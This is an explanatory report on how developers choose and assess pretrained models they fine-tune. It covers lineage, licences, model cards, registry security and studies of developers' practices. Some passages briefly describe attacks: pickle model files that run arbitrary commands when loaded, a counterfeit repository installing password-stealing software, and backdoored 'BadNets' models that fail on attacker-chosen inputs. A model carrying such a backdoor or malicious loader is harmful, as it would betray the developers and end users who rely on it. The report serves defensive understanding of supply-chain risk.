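# How Developers Assess the Risks of Pretrained Models They Fine-Tune: Selection Practices and Documentation Gaps

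## Pretrained models and what their users inherit

A pretrained model is an AI model that an organisation has already trained on a large, general body of data and that others reuse or adapt. Most developers who build on AI start from one, largely because of cost. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Whoever trained or published the model is the upstream developer, and whoever builds software on it is the downstream developer. The downstream developer gets the model's abilities without paying for the original training, but also gets its flaws. Testing can reveal some of these flaws, but for others, such as private data in the training set, the downstream developer depends heavily on what the upstream developer chose to document.

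### How developers make and remake a model

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. During pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model and adjust the weights when its output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model may answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. In a later stage called safety training, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests and penalise harmful output, often guided by human ratings.

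Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, to fit the model to a task such as reading radiological images. A developer can let this training change all the weights, or can freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most widely used adapter method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. In the notation of *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026), it changes a table of weights W like this:

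$$W_{\text{finetuned}} = W_{\text{pretrained}} + sBA$$

Here B and A are two thin tables of numbers that the developer trains, and s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The pretrained weights stay in the sum unchanged, but the added term can alter how the whole model behaves.

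Three other techniques also turn one model into another:

- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory. Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public site for downloading models, suggests that publishers offer quantized versions for users with limited computing power.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It can run on consumer hardware and needs little expertise, and according to *Model Merging* (2026) roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard came from it.
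- Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Each technique produces a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. A model's lineage is its chain of parents and the steps between them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree five generations deep. A developer who picks a model near the bottom of such a tree relies on the work of several strangers.

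### From upstream developer to end user

Pretrained models usually reach users through a model registry, a public site that hosts models for download. An upstream developer uploads the weights with some accompanying text, a downstream developer downloads and often fine-tunes them, and an end user uses the result in a product. Hugging Face is the largest registry, with 2.9 million public model records when Erfan, Ryan and Rahman took a snapshot for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026).

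Each party can take steps to reduce risk. The non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub held a workshop in April 2024 to identify those steps, and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* uses sexual images made without the subject's consent as an example. The upstream developer can screen the training data, whoever adapts the model can add content filters, the registry can take down models built to make such images, and the application developer can let users report abuse. The organisers also warned that with so many parties involved, some responsibilities can end up with no one, and that poor documentation makes this worse.

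The parties differ much more in what they can see than in what they can do. The upstream developer has the training data, the training code and every test result, including unpublished ones. The registry has the uploaded files and any text that came with them. A downstream developer who downloads the weights can run any test they like, but usually lacks the training data and code because most publishers of "open" models release only the weights. One who uses the model through an API, a connection for sending requests to someone else's servers, cannot inspect even the weights. The end user sees little beyond the product's output.

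A model is also harder to fix after people have downloaded it. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once, but a developer cannot recall downloaded copies or make sure that anyone installs a repaired version.

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. An outside developer noticed an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed the link, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission and promised to state origins more clearly. Cursor published its training recipe, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data that the company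 added for the successor, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed.

### Four kinds of inherited risk

The most familiar inherited risks are biased, harmful or unreliable outputs. A well-documented early case is a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, built to score the toxicity of online comments. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested two versions on artificial sentences that differed only in their identity term. The initial version performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and a later version did much better. A forum that had built its comment screening on the initial version would have inherited the error even if its own code was correct. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such problems. Biases tend to pass from the source model to the fine-tuned one, a pattern that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic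 Fairness* (2026) calls bias transfer. Most of the research behind that finding concerns language models.

Training data can carry a different kind of risk. Partnership on AI lists personal information, material that infringes copyright, and images of child sexual abuse among the things upstream developers should filter out. For example, if a firm fine-tunes a language model for customer service and the original training data included another company's leaked customer list, a user who types the start of an entry might receive the rest. The firm never held the list and would have had little reason to test for it.

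Model files can also expose users to attack. Many publishers still save models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Python, the programming language most used for AI, carries out those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that runs any command on the user's computer, so loading the model is enough to trigger the attack. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid this risk because they hold only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. That figure measures exposure, and perhaps few of the files are malicious: of the 8,859 that Hugging Face's scanner had rated, 21 were labeled "unsafe".

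Attackers also use cruder methods. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool for removing personal details from text. Its creator had copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word to help lure victims, and had added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. Victims had to run the script themselves, as the instructions told them to.

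Users of a fine-tuned model can also inherit legal terms from its parent. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is mostly permissive. It lets anyone use, change and sell the software, and disclaims all warranties, including fitness for any particular purpose. But one condition, quoted by a user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the Kimi name. This also applies to products built on derivatives. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership, so the episode isn't evidence of a breach, but it shows how a company can be subject to a condition from a parent model its customers had never heard of. Reading only the nearest licence may not be enough. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend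 to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes departing from the upstream model's terms.

### What a model card was meant to contain

Mitchell and colleagues presented their proposal at a conference in January 2019. A model card was to be a record of one or two pages, published with a trained model, that would let people judge whether the model suited their situation. They suggested nine sections:

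1. Model details: who made it, when, which version, under what licence.
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors that might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting.
4. Metrics, and the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data.
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups.
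8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks publishers to report a model's performance separately for different groups of people, because an average score can hide poor performance for some of them. This breakdown, the seventh section of a model card, is central to the proposal. The paper asks for much less about training data, accepting that companies might treat it as proprietary and give only a rough description.

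One of the two worked examples in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a smile detector that its developers pretrained for face recognition and then fine-tuned. It wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did people in other groups. Under "training data", the card lists only CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and does not describe the face-recognition stage separately. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the fault came from the parent model or from the fine-tuning. This is a small documentation gap, meaning that information a downstream developer needs for a risk assessment is absent, outdated, misplaced or wrong.

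Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing used alongside them.

On Hugging Face, the model card serves as a model's main page. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to describe intended uses, limitations, training, datasets and test results. It also provides a field for naming the base model and stating whether the new model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge of it. Hugging Face lets publishers upload a model without a card, and about a third of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had none.

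An AI bill of materials is a newer, machine-readable document that contains some of the same information as a model card. It is a structured list of the models, datasets and software that went into an AI system. According to Erfan and colleagues, a card mainly describes behaviour and intended use, while a bill of materials organises supply-chain information so that software can process it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum contents for these documents. The minimum for each model includes its producer, version, licence, known limitations and lineage, including any model it was fine-tuned from. It also includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. Comparing this hash with one that the upstream developer has published elsewhere would help a developer detect a counterfeit like the Privacy Filter copy.

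### What a risk assessment would ask

The selection stage is the period before development in which a developer sets requirements and picks a model. Assessing risk at this stage means asking what the model is made from, how its original developers tested it and for what use, and whether that use matches the planned one.

The question of origin covers the model's whole lineage, including the data and licence at each step. The developer also needs test results for the exact version on offer, because models with the same name can differ sharply in their errors, as the two toxicity classifiers did. Upstream documents can supply the intended use, but only the downstream developer can compare it with the planned use. The smile detector's card recommends it for light uses such as finding cheerful photographs and rules out detecting emotion. A shop that wanted to gauge its customers' moods could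 have learned from the card that the model was unsuitable before writing any code.

We need several kinds of evidence to learn whether developers ask these questions and whether they could get answers. Interviews and public issue reports show how developers explain their choices and where they got stuck, but only for those who agreed to talk or chose to post. Mixed-method studies compare such accounts with other records. A survey of both publishers and users can show where the information publishers offer differs from what users want, but it still relies on self-reports.

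Other researchers study the models and their pages. Erfan and colleagues checked 97,940 models for missing fields. This kind of count can show what publishers disclosed, but not whether it was true or whether anyone read it. Lineage research, such as that by Laufer and colleagues, maps which models derive from which, mostly using what publishers declare. To learn whether fine-tuning itself removes or adds a risk, researchers need controlled experiments that compare a model before and after. A downstream developer's own tests come closest to real use, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Laws and standards establish what developers must disclose, which may differ from what they do disclose.

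## Interviews and issue reports on choosing and reusing models

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) reported the first interview study of how developers choose models on Hugging Face. They ranked the site's paying and non-paying users by how many models each had uploaded, contacted the top 50 in each group, and interviewed the 12 who responded. They reported a 24% response rate, but 12 out of 100 is 12%. Seven interviewees worked for small organisations, 11 worked with language models, and all 12 rated their deep-learning skills as intermediate or expert.

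Each participant had uploaded at least four models, and one had uploaded 2,500. They published models as well as using them, and probably knew more than a typical downstream developer who fine-tunes one model for one product. Jiang and colleagues stopped recruiting because they heard nothing substantially new after the seventh interview, but a more varied group might still have raised new points.

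### From task to deployment

The participants described similar routines, which Jiang and colleagues combined into a four-stage workflow. Their description includes no check for bias, harmful output, leaked data or malicious files, although one could be added at any stage.

In the first stage, reusability assessment, a developer defines the task and its requirements, including input and output, speed, size and licence, then decides whether to reuse a model or build one. Three participants reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own. Licensing is the only requirement in the published workflow that directly concerns an inherited risk. A developer could also specify at this stage which errors would be unacceptable, or which groups of people the model must serve equally well.

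In the second stage, model selection, the developer picks an architecture (the design of the network) and then a trained model that uses it. The developer could check for risks at this stage by reading the model card, confirming who published the model and tracing its lineage, and could still reject the model without losing any fine-tuning work. Participants mostly relied on quicker signals. Most looked at popularity, and four looked for suitable training data, such as text in the right language. They commonly chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they inferred from the companies' reputation that "the datasets are carefully cleaned".

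Downstream evaluation, the third stage, is the obvious place to test for bias or harmful output because the developer already has the candidate models running. Participants described downloading a few models, fine-tuning them and comparing the results on their own task. If the results were disappointing, they could go back and choose again. Three participants gave performance and architecture equal weight. Another would not use a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was higher.

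In the last stage, deployment, the developer fits the model to the hardware it will run on. Participants worried about size, robustness and documentation. One described using quantized models. A developer who quantizes a model after testing it would need to repeat the tests on the smaller version. Another participant called robustness and explainability "very key factors" in real-world deployment. This is about as close as the published account comes to describing a final safety check.

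One participant refused to send sensitive data to models running on Hugging Face's servers because of the privacy risk. This decision concerned where to run a model, and the same person could still have downloaded one without checking it. No participant described a safety check, but some may have run one. The interviewers asked about selection, useful attributes and trust, and Jiang and colleagues do not report asking directly about safety tests.

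### What participants wanted to know

Almost all participants valued popularity. One thought that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try". Another believed that popular models tend to be maintained and that popularity can indicate quality. Some cared less about maintenance because they planned to retrain the model on their own data.

Jiang and colleagues also asked about three attributes specific to deep learning:

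- Provenance is how well a developer can trace a model's origin. Participants wanted details of datasets and architecture, performance tables and training logs.
- Reproducibility is whether someone else can get the accuracy and speed that the publisher claims. This depends on details such as the training settings and the hardware.
- Portability is how easily a developer can move the model to another project or machine. Participants included the licence here, along with running costs and fine-tuning instructions.

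Provenance comes closest to what a risk assessment needs, but participants often wanted it for other reasons. Four asked for more detail about datasets because publishers process data differently, which makes their models hard to compare. The same details would also help someone looking for private or biased data.

When asked about challenges, 10 of the 12 interviewees mentioned missing information, 9 mentioned gaps between claimed and actual performance, and 3 mentioned security or privacy risks. The missing information included datasets, licences and robustness. One participant blamed Hugging Face for not requiring documentation, but Jiang and colleagues found that robustness information was also missing because some publishers had never measured it. A stricter documentation rule would not fill that gap unless it also required publishers to test robustness.

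Two participants sometimes failed to match the published performance even when they used the publisher's steps, model, data and hardware. A developer with that experience has reason to doubt a safety figure published alongside the performance results.

The security and privacy concerns were more speculative. One participant worried about models trained with malicious intent and recalled a chatbot built from a racist discussion forum. Another pointed out that it is hard to know "what exactly generated the model" without training logs.

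In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later checked the popularity finding against registry data. Models with more downloads had more fine-tuned derivatives, but the link was weak. By their best-fit line, a model with ten times the downloads had only about 1.4 times as many derivatives. The interviewees may have overstated how much popularity guided them, or many popular models may attract people who run them unchanged.

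Jones and colleagues also compared four snapshots of the 1,000 most downloaded models, taken between June 2022 and April 2024, and found that about half the models were replaced from one snapshot to the next. In all, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages on NPM, the main registry of JavaScript software. Heavy use can expose a model's flaws, but with turnover this fast, users may switch to another model before anyone finds them.

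### The registry in August 2022 and since

Jiang and colleagues also copied 63,182 model repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022 to see how far the site protected its users. One protection they measured was commit signing, and only 132 of the repositories, or 0.21%, had signed commits. A commit is a saved set of changes to a repository, and the software that records it accepts any author name a person types. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns that anyone could submit a change as Elon Musk. A signature made with a private key proves who submitted a change, though not that the model is safe.

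Organisations could also prove to Hugging Face that they controlled the web address they claimed, but only 199 of 6,243 (3.19%) had done so. Developers who chose a model because of the company behind it could not rely on a lack of verification to expose an impostor, since so few genuine organisations were verified.

Popular models could also lack documentation. The ninth most downloaded model, a version of the language model SpanBERT, had no model card despite 6.9 million downloads a month. Few publishers gave performance results in a form that software could read. Even in the category where this was most common, only 17% of models had them.

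These figures are out of date. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site hosted more than 3 million models by September 2026. Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He says Nvidia is the largest contributor of models and data to the site. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the largest registry and also be one of its main upstream developers.

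Users must still set up signing themselves, and there seems to be no newer count of signed repositories or verified organisations. Later research gives little reason to expect that signing has risen sharply. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound. Signing rates were near-perfect on Maven, a Java software registry that requires signatures, while news of major cyberattacks had no visible effect on any of the four registries. Signing rates are also low outside AI. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that users had correctly signed 9.65% of the commits they pushed, though this isn't directly comparable with the 0.21% figure, which is a share of repositories.

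Other protections have improved. In 2022, a member of an organisation who could edit one of its models could edit all of them. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes four levels of access, which let organisations limit what each member can do.

Hugging Face's antivirus scanner flagged none of the models in the 2022 snapshot. The company's current documentation, *Malware Scanning*, describes a scan of every file at each commit. The site now also has a scanner for pickle files and uses scanners from two outside security firms, Protect AI and JFrog. In Qin and colleagues' 2026 sample, scans flagged 21 pickle files as unsafe. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether attackers have become more active or the scanners have improved.

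### What goes wrong after the choice

Issue reports are public GitHub tickets in which users and developers report bugs, ask questions or request features. They are written in the course of the work, whereas interviews depend on memory. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, analysed 840 issue reports to identify the problems pretrained models cause in finished software.

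They started from a dataset of 28,575 GitHub projects that reused pretrained models, compiled in July 2023. They kept projects that used models with more than 2,000 downloads, then applied thresholds for size, popularity and activity. They removed projects that were not written in Python or not mainly in English. They then inspected the rest by hand and dropped research code, model repositories and tools for AI specialists. The remaining projects were software for other people, such as image editors and a program that tags medical concepts in text.

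Two researchers then separately labelled 100 issues as related to pretrained models or not. Their agreement was only moderate, so they refined the criteria and labelled another 100, and their agreement score rose to 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them labelled the remaining issues alone. This left 840 relevant reports from 31 projects. The team built its categories from the reports by giving each problem a short label, grouping similar labels, and revising the groups after every 50 reports. Some reports contained several problems, so the team identified 915 problems in total.

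| Category | Problems | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 178 | 19.5% | Input data in the wrong format |
| Performance and output quality | 172 | 18.8% | Blank or distorted images |
| Software environment | 118 | 12.9% | Conflicting library versions |
| Information and documentation | 115 | 12.6% | Outdated instructions |
| Hardware and computing resources | 115 | 12.6% | Not enough memory |
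| Model files and configuration | 111 | 12.1% | Missing model files |
| Requests for new functions | 106 | 11.6% | Support for another model |

None of the seven categories covers bias, harmful output or private data in a model's answers. The closest is a group of six problems within "model files and configuration" that combines security with denied access to files. Its two security examples are a spam attack on a project's download server and careless handling of access keys for a paid model. Both come from how the projects ran their own systems, not from a flaw in a pretrained model. A complaint about bias could have been counted among the 106 cases of poor output, but the published examples there are visual glitches and badly formatted text.

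When people requested new functions, at least some maintainers weighed the risk of misuse along with cost, complexity and accuracy, and they rejected some requests. But hardly anyone reported harm from existing functions.

Most of the 115 documentation problems also had little to do with risk. In 61 cases, people wanted to know how to do something, such as use their own model with the software. Another 36 concerned missing or faulty guides, tutorials and demonstrations. The remaining 18, or 2% of all problems, were requests for further information, including the original training settings and scripts. A risk assessment might use those details, but people generally wanted them to understand or extend the software.

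Problems with pretrained models also took longer to resolve. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared 401 closed issues about models with 401 other closed issues from the same projects. The issues about models stayed open for 40 days on average, compared with 26 days for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against a threshold of 0.05), so a different random sample might not have produced it. These times also include days when nobody was working on the issue.

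The differences between categories were clearer. Hardware problems closed fastest, while performance and output problems took 79 days on average. Within that category, training and evaluation problems took 202 days. Fixing a model's behaviour can mean retraining it or changing its data, which a downstream developer may be unable to do properly without the upstream developer's records.

An earlier study found a similar pattern among people asking for help. In *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024) coded 455 discussions from Hugging Face's forum, from July 2020 to June 2023. Of the 737 problems they found, 60 (8.1%) concerned documentation and tutorials, and nine (1.2%) concerned privacy or security. Over half of the documentation problems were about Hugging Face's official tutorials and examples. Another 49 problems came from users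 who did not understand what a model was or what it did, which would make it hard to judge whether the model suited their purpose.

Those users were unlikely to get an answer from whoever had uploaded the model. Taraghi and colleagues compared usernames and found that only 3.1% of the people and organisations that had uploaded models were also on the forum. Users could not rely on model cards either, since only 52% of models had one in June 2023.

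In the interviews, 10 of 12 people complained of missing information, but documentation made up only about an eighth of the problems on GitHub and a twelfth of those on the forum. The interview figure counts people who mentioned the problem at least once, while the others count separate problems. People may also see no point in reporting a gap to someone who can't fill it. The maintainers of an image editor, for example, usually don't know what data an upstream developer used.

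The GitHub sample is also narrow. One of its 31 projects supplied 239 of the 840 reports, and all 31 were open-source. A bank or hospital that fine-tunes a model for internal use would record its problems in a private system, and it may face higher stakes and apply stricter checks.

### Risks that nobody notices

For a problem to become an issue report, someone has to notice it, connect it to the software and post about it. This is easy with a crash, because the program stops and often displays an error message, but it is usually harder with biased output. Suppose a program for tagging diagnoses in medical notes misses more of them in notes about women. Every note still gets plausible tags, and a doctor who spots a missing one will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Revealing the pattern would require a breakdown of results by group, like the one Mitchell and colleagues wanted on model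 cards.

Attackers can also plant hidden flaws in a model. Jiang and colleagues describe "BadNets", models that do well on standard tests but fail on inputs the attacker has chosen. A developer using such a model could describe a careful comparison of several candidates in an interview and honestly report no security problems. A developer who found the flaw might report it privately to avoid helping other attackers. We therefore can't tell from the handful of security reports on GitHub and the forum whether inherited flaws are rare or whether few people look for them.

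Issue reports also leave out most of the selection stage, because people usually file them after a project has adopted a model. A developer who rejects a model over its training data has no reason to file a report. Only five of the 915 problems were requests to replace a model already in use, and Banyongrakkul and colleagues list efficiency, performance, cost and newer versions as the reasons.

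## A mixed-method study of developers' risk practices

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed downstream developers about their safety concerns and practices, including safety checks, which Jiang and colleagues do not report asking about directly. Gao and colleagues also surveyed a larger group and compared the answers with public records of AI failures. They concluded that developers are well aware of the risks but do too little about them early on, including when they choose a model. Their evidence that developers are aware of the risks is much stronger than their evidence that developers do too little about them.

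Gao and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2025 and have revised it several times. The latest version narrows the subject from "AI safety" to "AI failures", meaning cases where an AI component behaves in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way and causes immediate harm. The data predate the first version, so the figures describe developers before spring 2025.

### Interviews, a survey and 874 incidents

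The researchers analysed 16 interviews (18 in an earlier version of the paper), each about an hour long. They recruited five participants from their own professional networks and the others through Hugging Face. They started with the largest organisations on Hugging Face, but participants worked at organisations of various sizes. All had helped build software that reused pretrained models, mostly for language tasks.

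The interviews covered three stages of development in order: preparation and model selection, development and testing, and deployment and maintenance. The workflow from the 2023 interviews had four. The interviewers asked about concerns before practices. They didn't define AI safety, to avoid suggesting answers, but they redirected anyone who strayed to topics such as carbon emissions or superintelligence. They then grouped the answers into themes and counted how many people had raised each theme.

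For the second part, Gao and colleagues turned the themes into survey questions and obtained 86 responses from 130 recruits. They had to rely on people's own accounts of who they were, but removed anyone whose stated job did not fit the software they said they had built. Respondents rated how important each concern was, how often they followed certain practices, and how strongly they agreed that various things were challenging. The respondents generally had less deep learning experience than the interviewees.

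The third source was the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI systems. Members of the public submit reports and editors review them. Gao and colleagues downloaded all 874 incidents then in the database. Two researchers independently labelled each incident with one or more of the concerns from the interviews, then discussed their disagreements.

To check that they were applying the labels in the same way, the two researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

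$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the researchers agreed, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Suppose each researcher labels half of all incidents as reliability failures. If they labeled at random, they would agree half the time. With that level of chance agreement, the kappa of 0.71 that Gao and colleagues reached after two practice rounds of 50 incidents would mean that they agreed on a little over 85% of incidents.

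By a common rule of thumb, agreement from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". This is a respectable score, given how hard incident reports are to classify. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified 10 incidents from the same database. Their agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the EU AI Act risk level, even with a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. Incomplete reports were probably one reason.

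However, a single kappa can hide poor agreement on rare labels. Gao and colleagues eventually linked only four of the 874 incidents to pretraining data. At that rate, a practice round of 50 incidents would usually include no such cases, so the kappa of 0.71 is almost no evidence of how reliably the researchers could recognise them.

### Concerns compared with recorded failures

The interviews produced eight concerns. The table gives the number of interviewees who raised each one, its average importance in the survey, and the number of incidents labeled with it. Many incidents have more than one label.

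| Concern | Interviewees (of 16) | Importance (out of 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 (7.6%) |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 (2.1%) |
| Risks in pretraining data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Insecure storage or transfer of data and models | 4 | 4.35 | 27 (3.1%) |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 (27.7%) |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 440 (50.3%) |
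| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 (32.4%) |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 (30.9%) |

Most survey respondents rated every concern on the list as "very important" or "extremely important", especially checking the pretraining data (96%) and the fine-tuning data (97%). The share was lowest for harmful or biased output (78%), although more interviewees had raised it than any other concern. But calling a risk important takes no effort, and respondents did not have to choose between concerns or say how much time they would spend on them.

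Gao and colleagues found that irresponsible or unintended use received the lowest importance score, yet appeared in nearly a third of the incidents. In a typical case, an employer let software decide whom to lay off, with no human review. In 15.1% of incidents, someone had used an unreliable model for an unintended purpose. The researchers concluded that developers pay too little attention to how people will use their software.

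That conclusion holds only if the incidents resemble what the developers were building, and many do not. The database has a higher proportion of safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars that run red lights, than the developers' projects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees did not necessarily build any of the systems in the database, so they drew no direct links between the interviewees and the incidents.

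The incident shares also describe the database only as of early 2025. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported that the database had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026. Of the 148 incidents added in the previous three months, the largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Many of these involved people using finished tools to deceive others, which no check on a pretrained model during selection would have prevented.

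Atherton, who edits the roundups, warns against using such numbers to measure how often harm occurs. For example, the same batch contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports about manipulated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier ones. The broader trend may still be real. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses language models to classify the whole database, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness declined between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose each year. If the trend is real, a recount today might well find a smaller share for unreliable models than the 50.3% that Gao and colleagues found.

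### Why incident reports rarely point to pretraining data

In the table's most puzzling row, nearly all survey respondents considered pretraining data important to check, but the researchers could connect it to only 0.5% of recorded failures. This is more likely because the people who report incidents cannot trace failures back to the pretraining data than because developers worry about it too much.

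Suppose a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men. An applicant or a journalist can notice this and submit a report. The fault might come from the text an upstream developer used to pretrain the model, from the employer's past hiring decisions used to fine-tune it, or from the instructions the software sends it with each application. All three would look the same from outside, and the reporter usually can't run the base model on the same applications or search the training data to tell them apart. The incident would therefore enter the database as biased output, and a researcher labelling it later would have no grounds for adding a second label.

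Some of the 283 incidents with harmful, biased or inappropriate output may therefore have begun in pretraining data, but we can't tell how many. Gao and colleagues similarly note that people report fewer failures related to data because the database is "user-facing".

The database's editors face this problem too. They have a separate classification for causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, it distinguishes what is known about a failure from what is only likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that it relies on experts' technical knowledge to suggest possible causes. An expert can often make a good guess about why a self-driving car missed a pedestrian, but it is harder to guess which part of a model's training history made it insult someone, especially if the report doesn't name the model.

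The AI Incident Database also classifies incidents by timing. On one count, it listed 958 as "post-deployment" and 22 as "pre-deployment". Incidents generally become public only once people are using the product, so even a fault that began in pretraining is likely to be recorded as post-deployment.

Better investigations could eventually fill this gap. Investigators in aviation and some other industries have access to the equipment and records, and they publish what they find. Regulators have begun to require similar reports for AI, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that some reporting processes were still underdeveloped.

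### What developers described doing

Gao and colleagues found three practices that belong mainly to the selection stage. Five of the 16 interviewees described studying information about the model, such as research papers and benchmark results that dealt with its ethics or robustness. One of the five also read the scripts that store and load a model to look for malicious code, and recommended the Safetensors format. Three described examining the content of datasets, usually by reading a sample of the data or a summary on Hugging Face. Three described working out who the intended users would be and what information would be sensitive for them.

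Far more people described checks later in development. Fourteen said they tested their models for safety, 11 said they repeatedly improved their models or systems, and 10 said they built datasets for testing.

These tests varied widely in quality. One participant picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others used a second language model to grade answers for bias or invented facts, or had people review the answers that scored worst. One adapted a set of questions and answers about American culture to another culture's traditions. Another was making speech-recognition software for children in rural areas and found that it performed poorly on their accents. The team worked with local organisations to record more varied speech, then fine-tuned the model again.

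That last case shows what a developer can achieve without knowing much about the pretrained model. The team could observe the model's errors on rural children's speech and collect data to correct them, without needing to find out what caused them. The same approach would not work for private records hidden in the pretraining data.

Eight interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to follow good safety practice, and four relied on a model, dataset or library being popular. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Jiang and colleagues had found similar trust in large companies. Such trust may be reasonable if the company has tested the model for a similar use, but a developer who relies on reputation alone will not find out whether it has.

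In the survey, more than 80% of respondents said that ensuring the quality of their datasets was a regular or priority practice. Although they considered data the most important concern, they tested more often for problems in the model's behaviour than for problems with data or misuse, a statistically significant difference. About 16% gave testing for behaviour problems a low priority, compared with 23% for data and 27% for misuse.

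The developers paid less attention to documentation, with between 24% and 34% giving it a low priority, depending on the type of concern. In the interviews, one participant said that the company's auditors required a record of every decision, including the choice of pretrained model. Another described disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. A developer who publishes a fine-tuned model without recording how they tested it creates a documentation gap for whoever uses it next.

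Respondents were least likely to collect feedback from users about AI failures, and 12.8% never did so. Several open-source developers said they released their software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards. This makes developers less likely to discover flaws inherited from a pretrained model after release.

### What gets in the way

The researchers also asked survey respondents how far they agreed that each of 11 difficulties from the interviews was a challenge.

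| Challenge | Interviewees (of 16) | Agreement (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor documentation | 4 | 4.26 |
| Too few staff | 5 | 4.26 |
| Lack of technical knowledge | 3 | 4.21 |
| Lack of monitoring systems | 2 | 4.20 |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4 | 4.17 |
| Unreliable methods | 7 | 4.13 |
| Lack of tests and benchmarks | 6 | 4.09 |
| Monitoring and maintaining the model | 4 | 4.08 |
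| Unclear policies | 6 | 4.01 |
| Too little money or time | 6 | 4.00 |
| Trade-offs between performance and safety | 3 | 3.72 |

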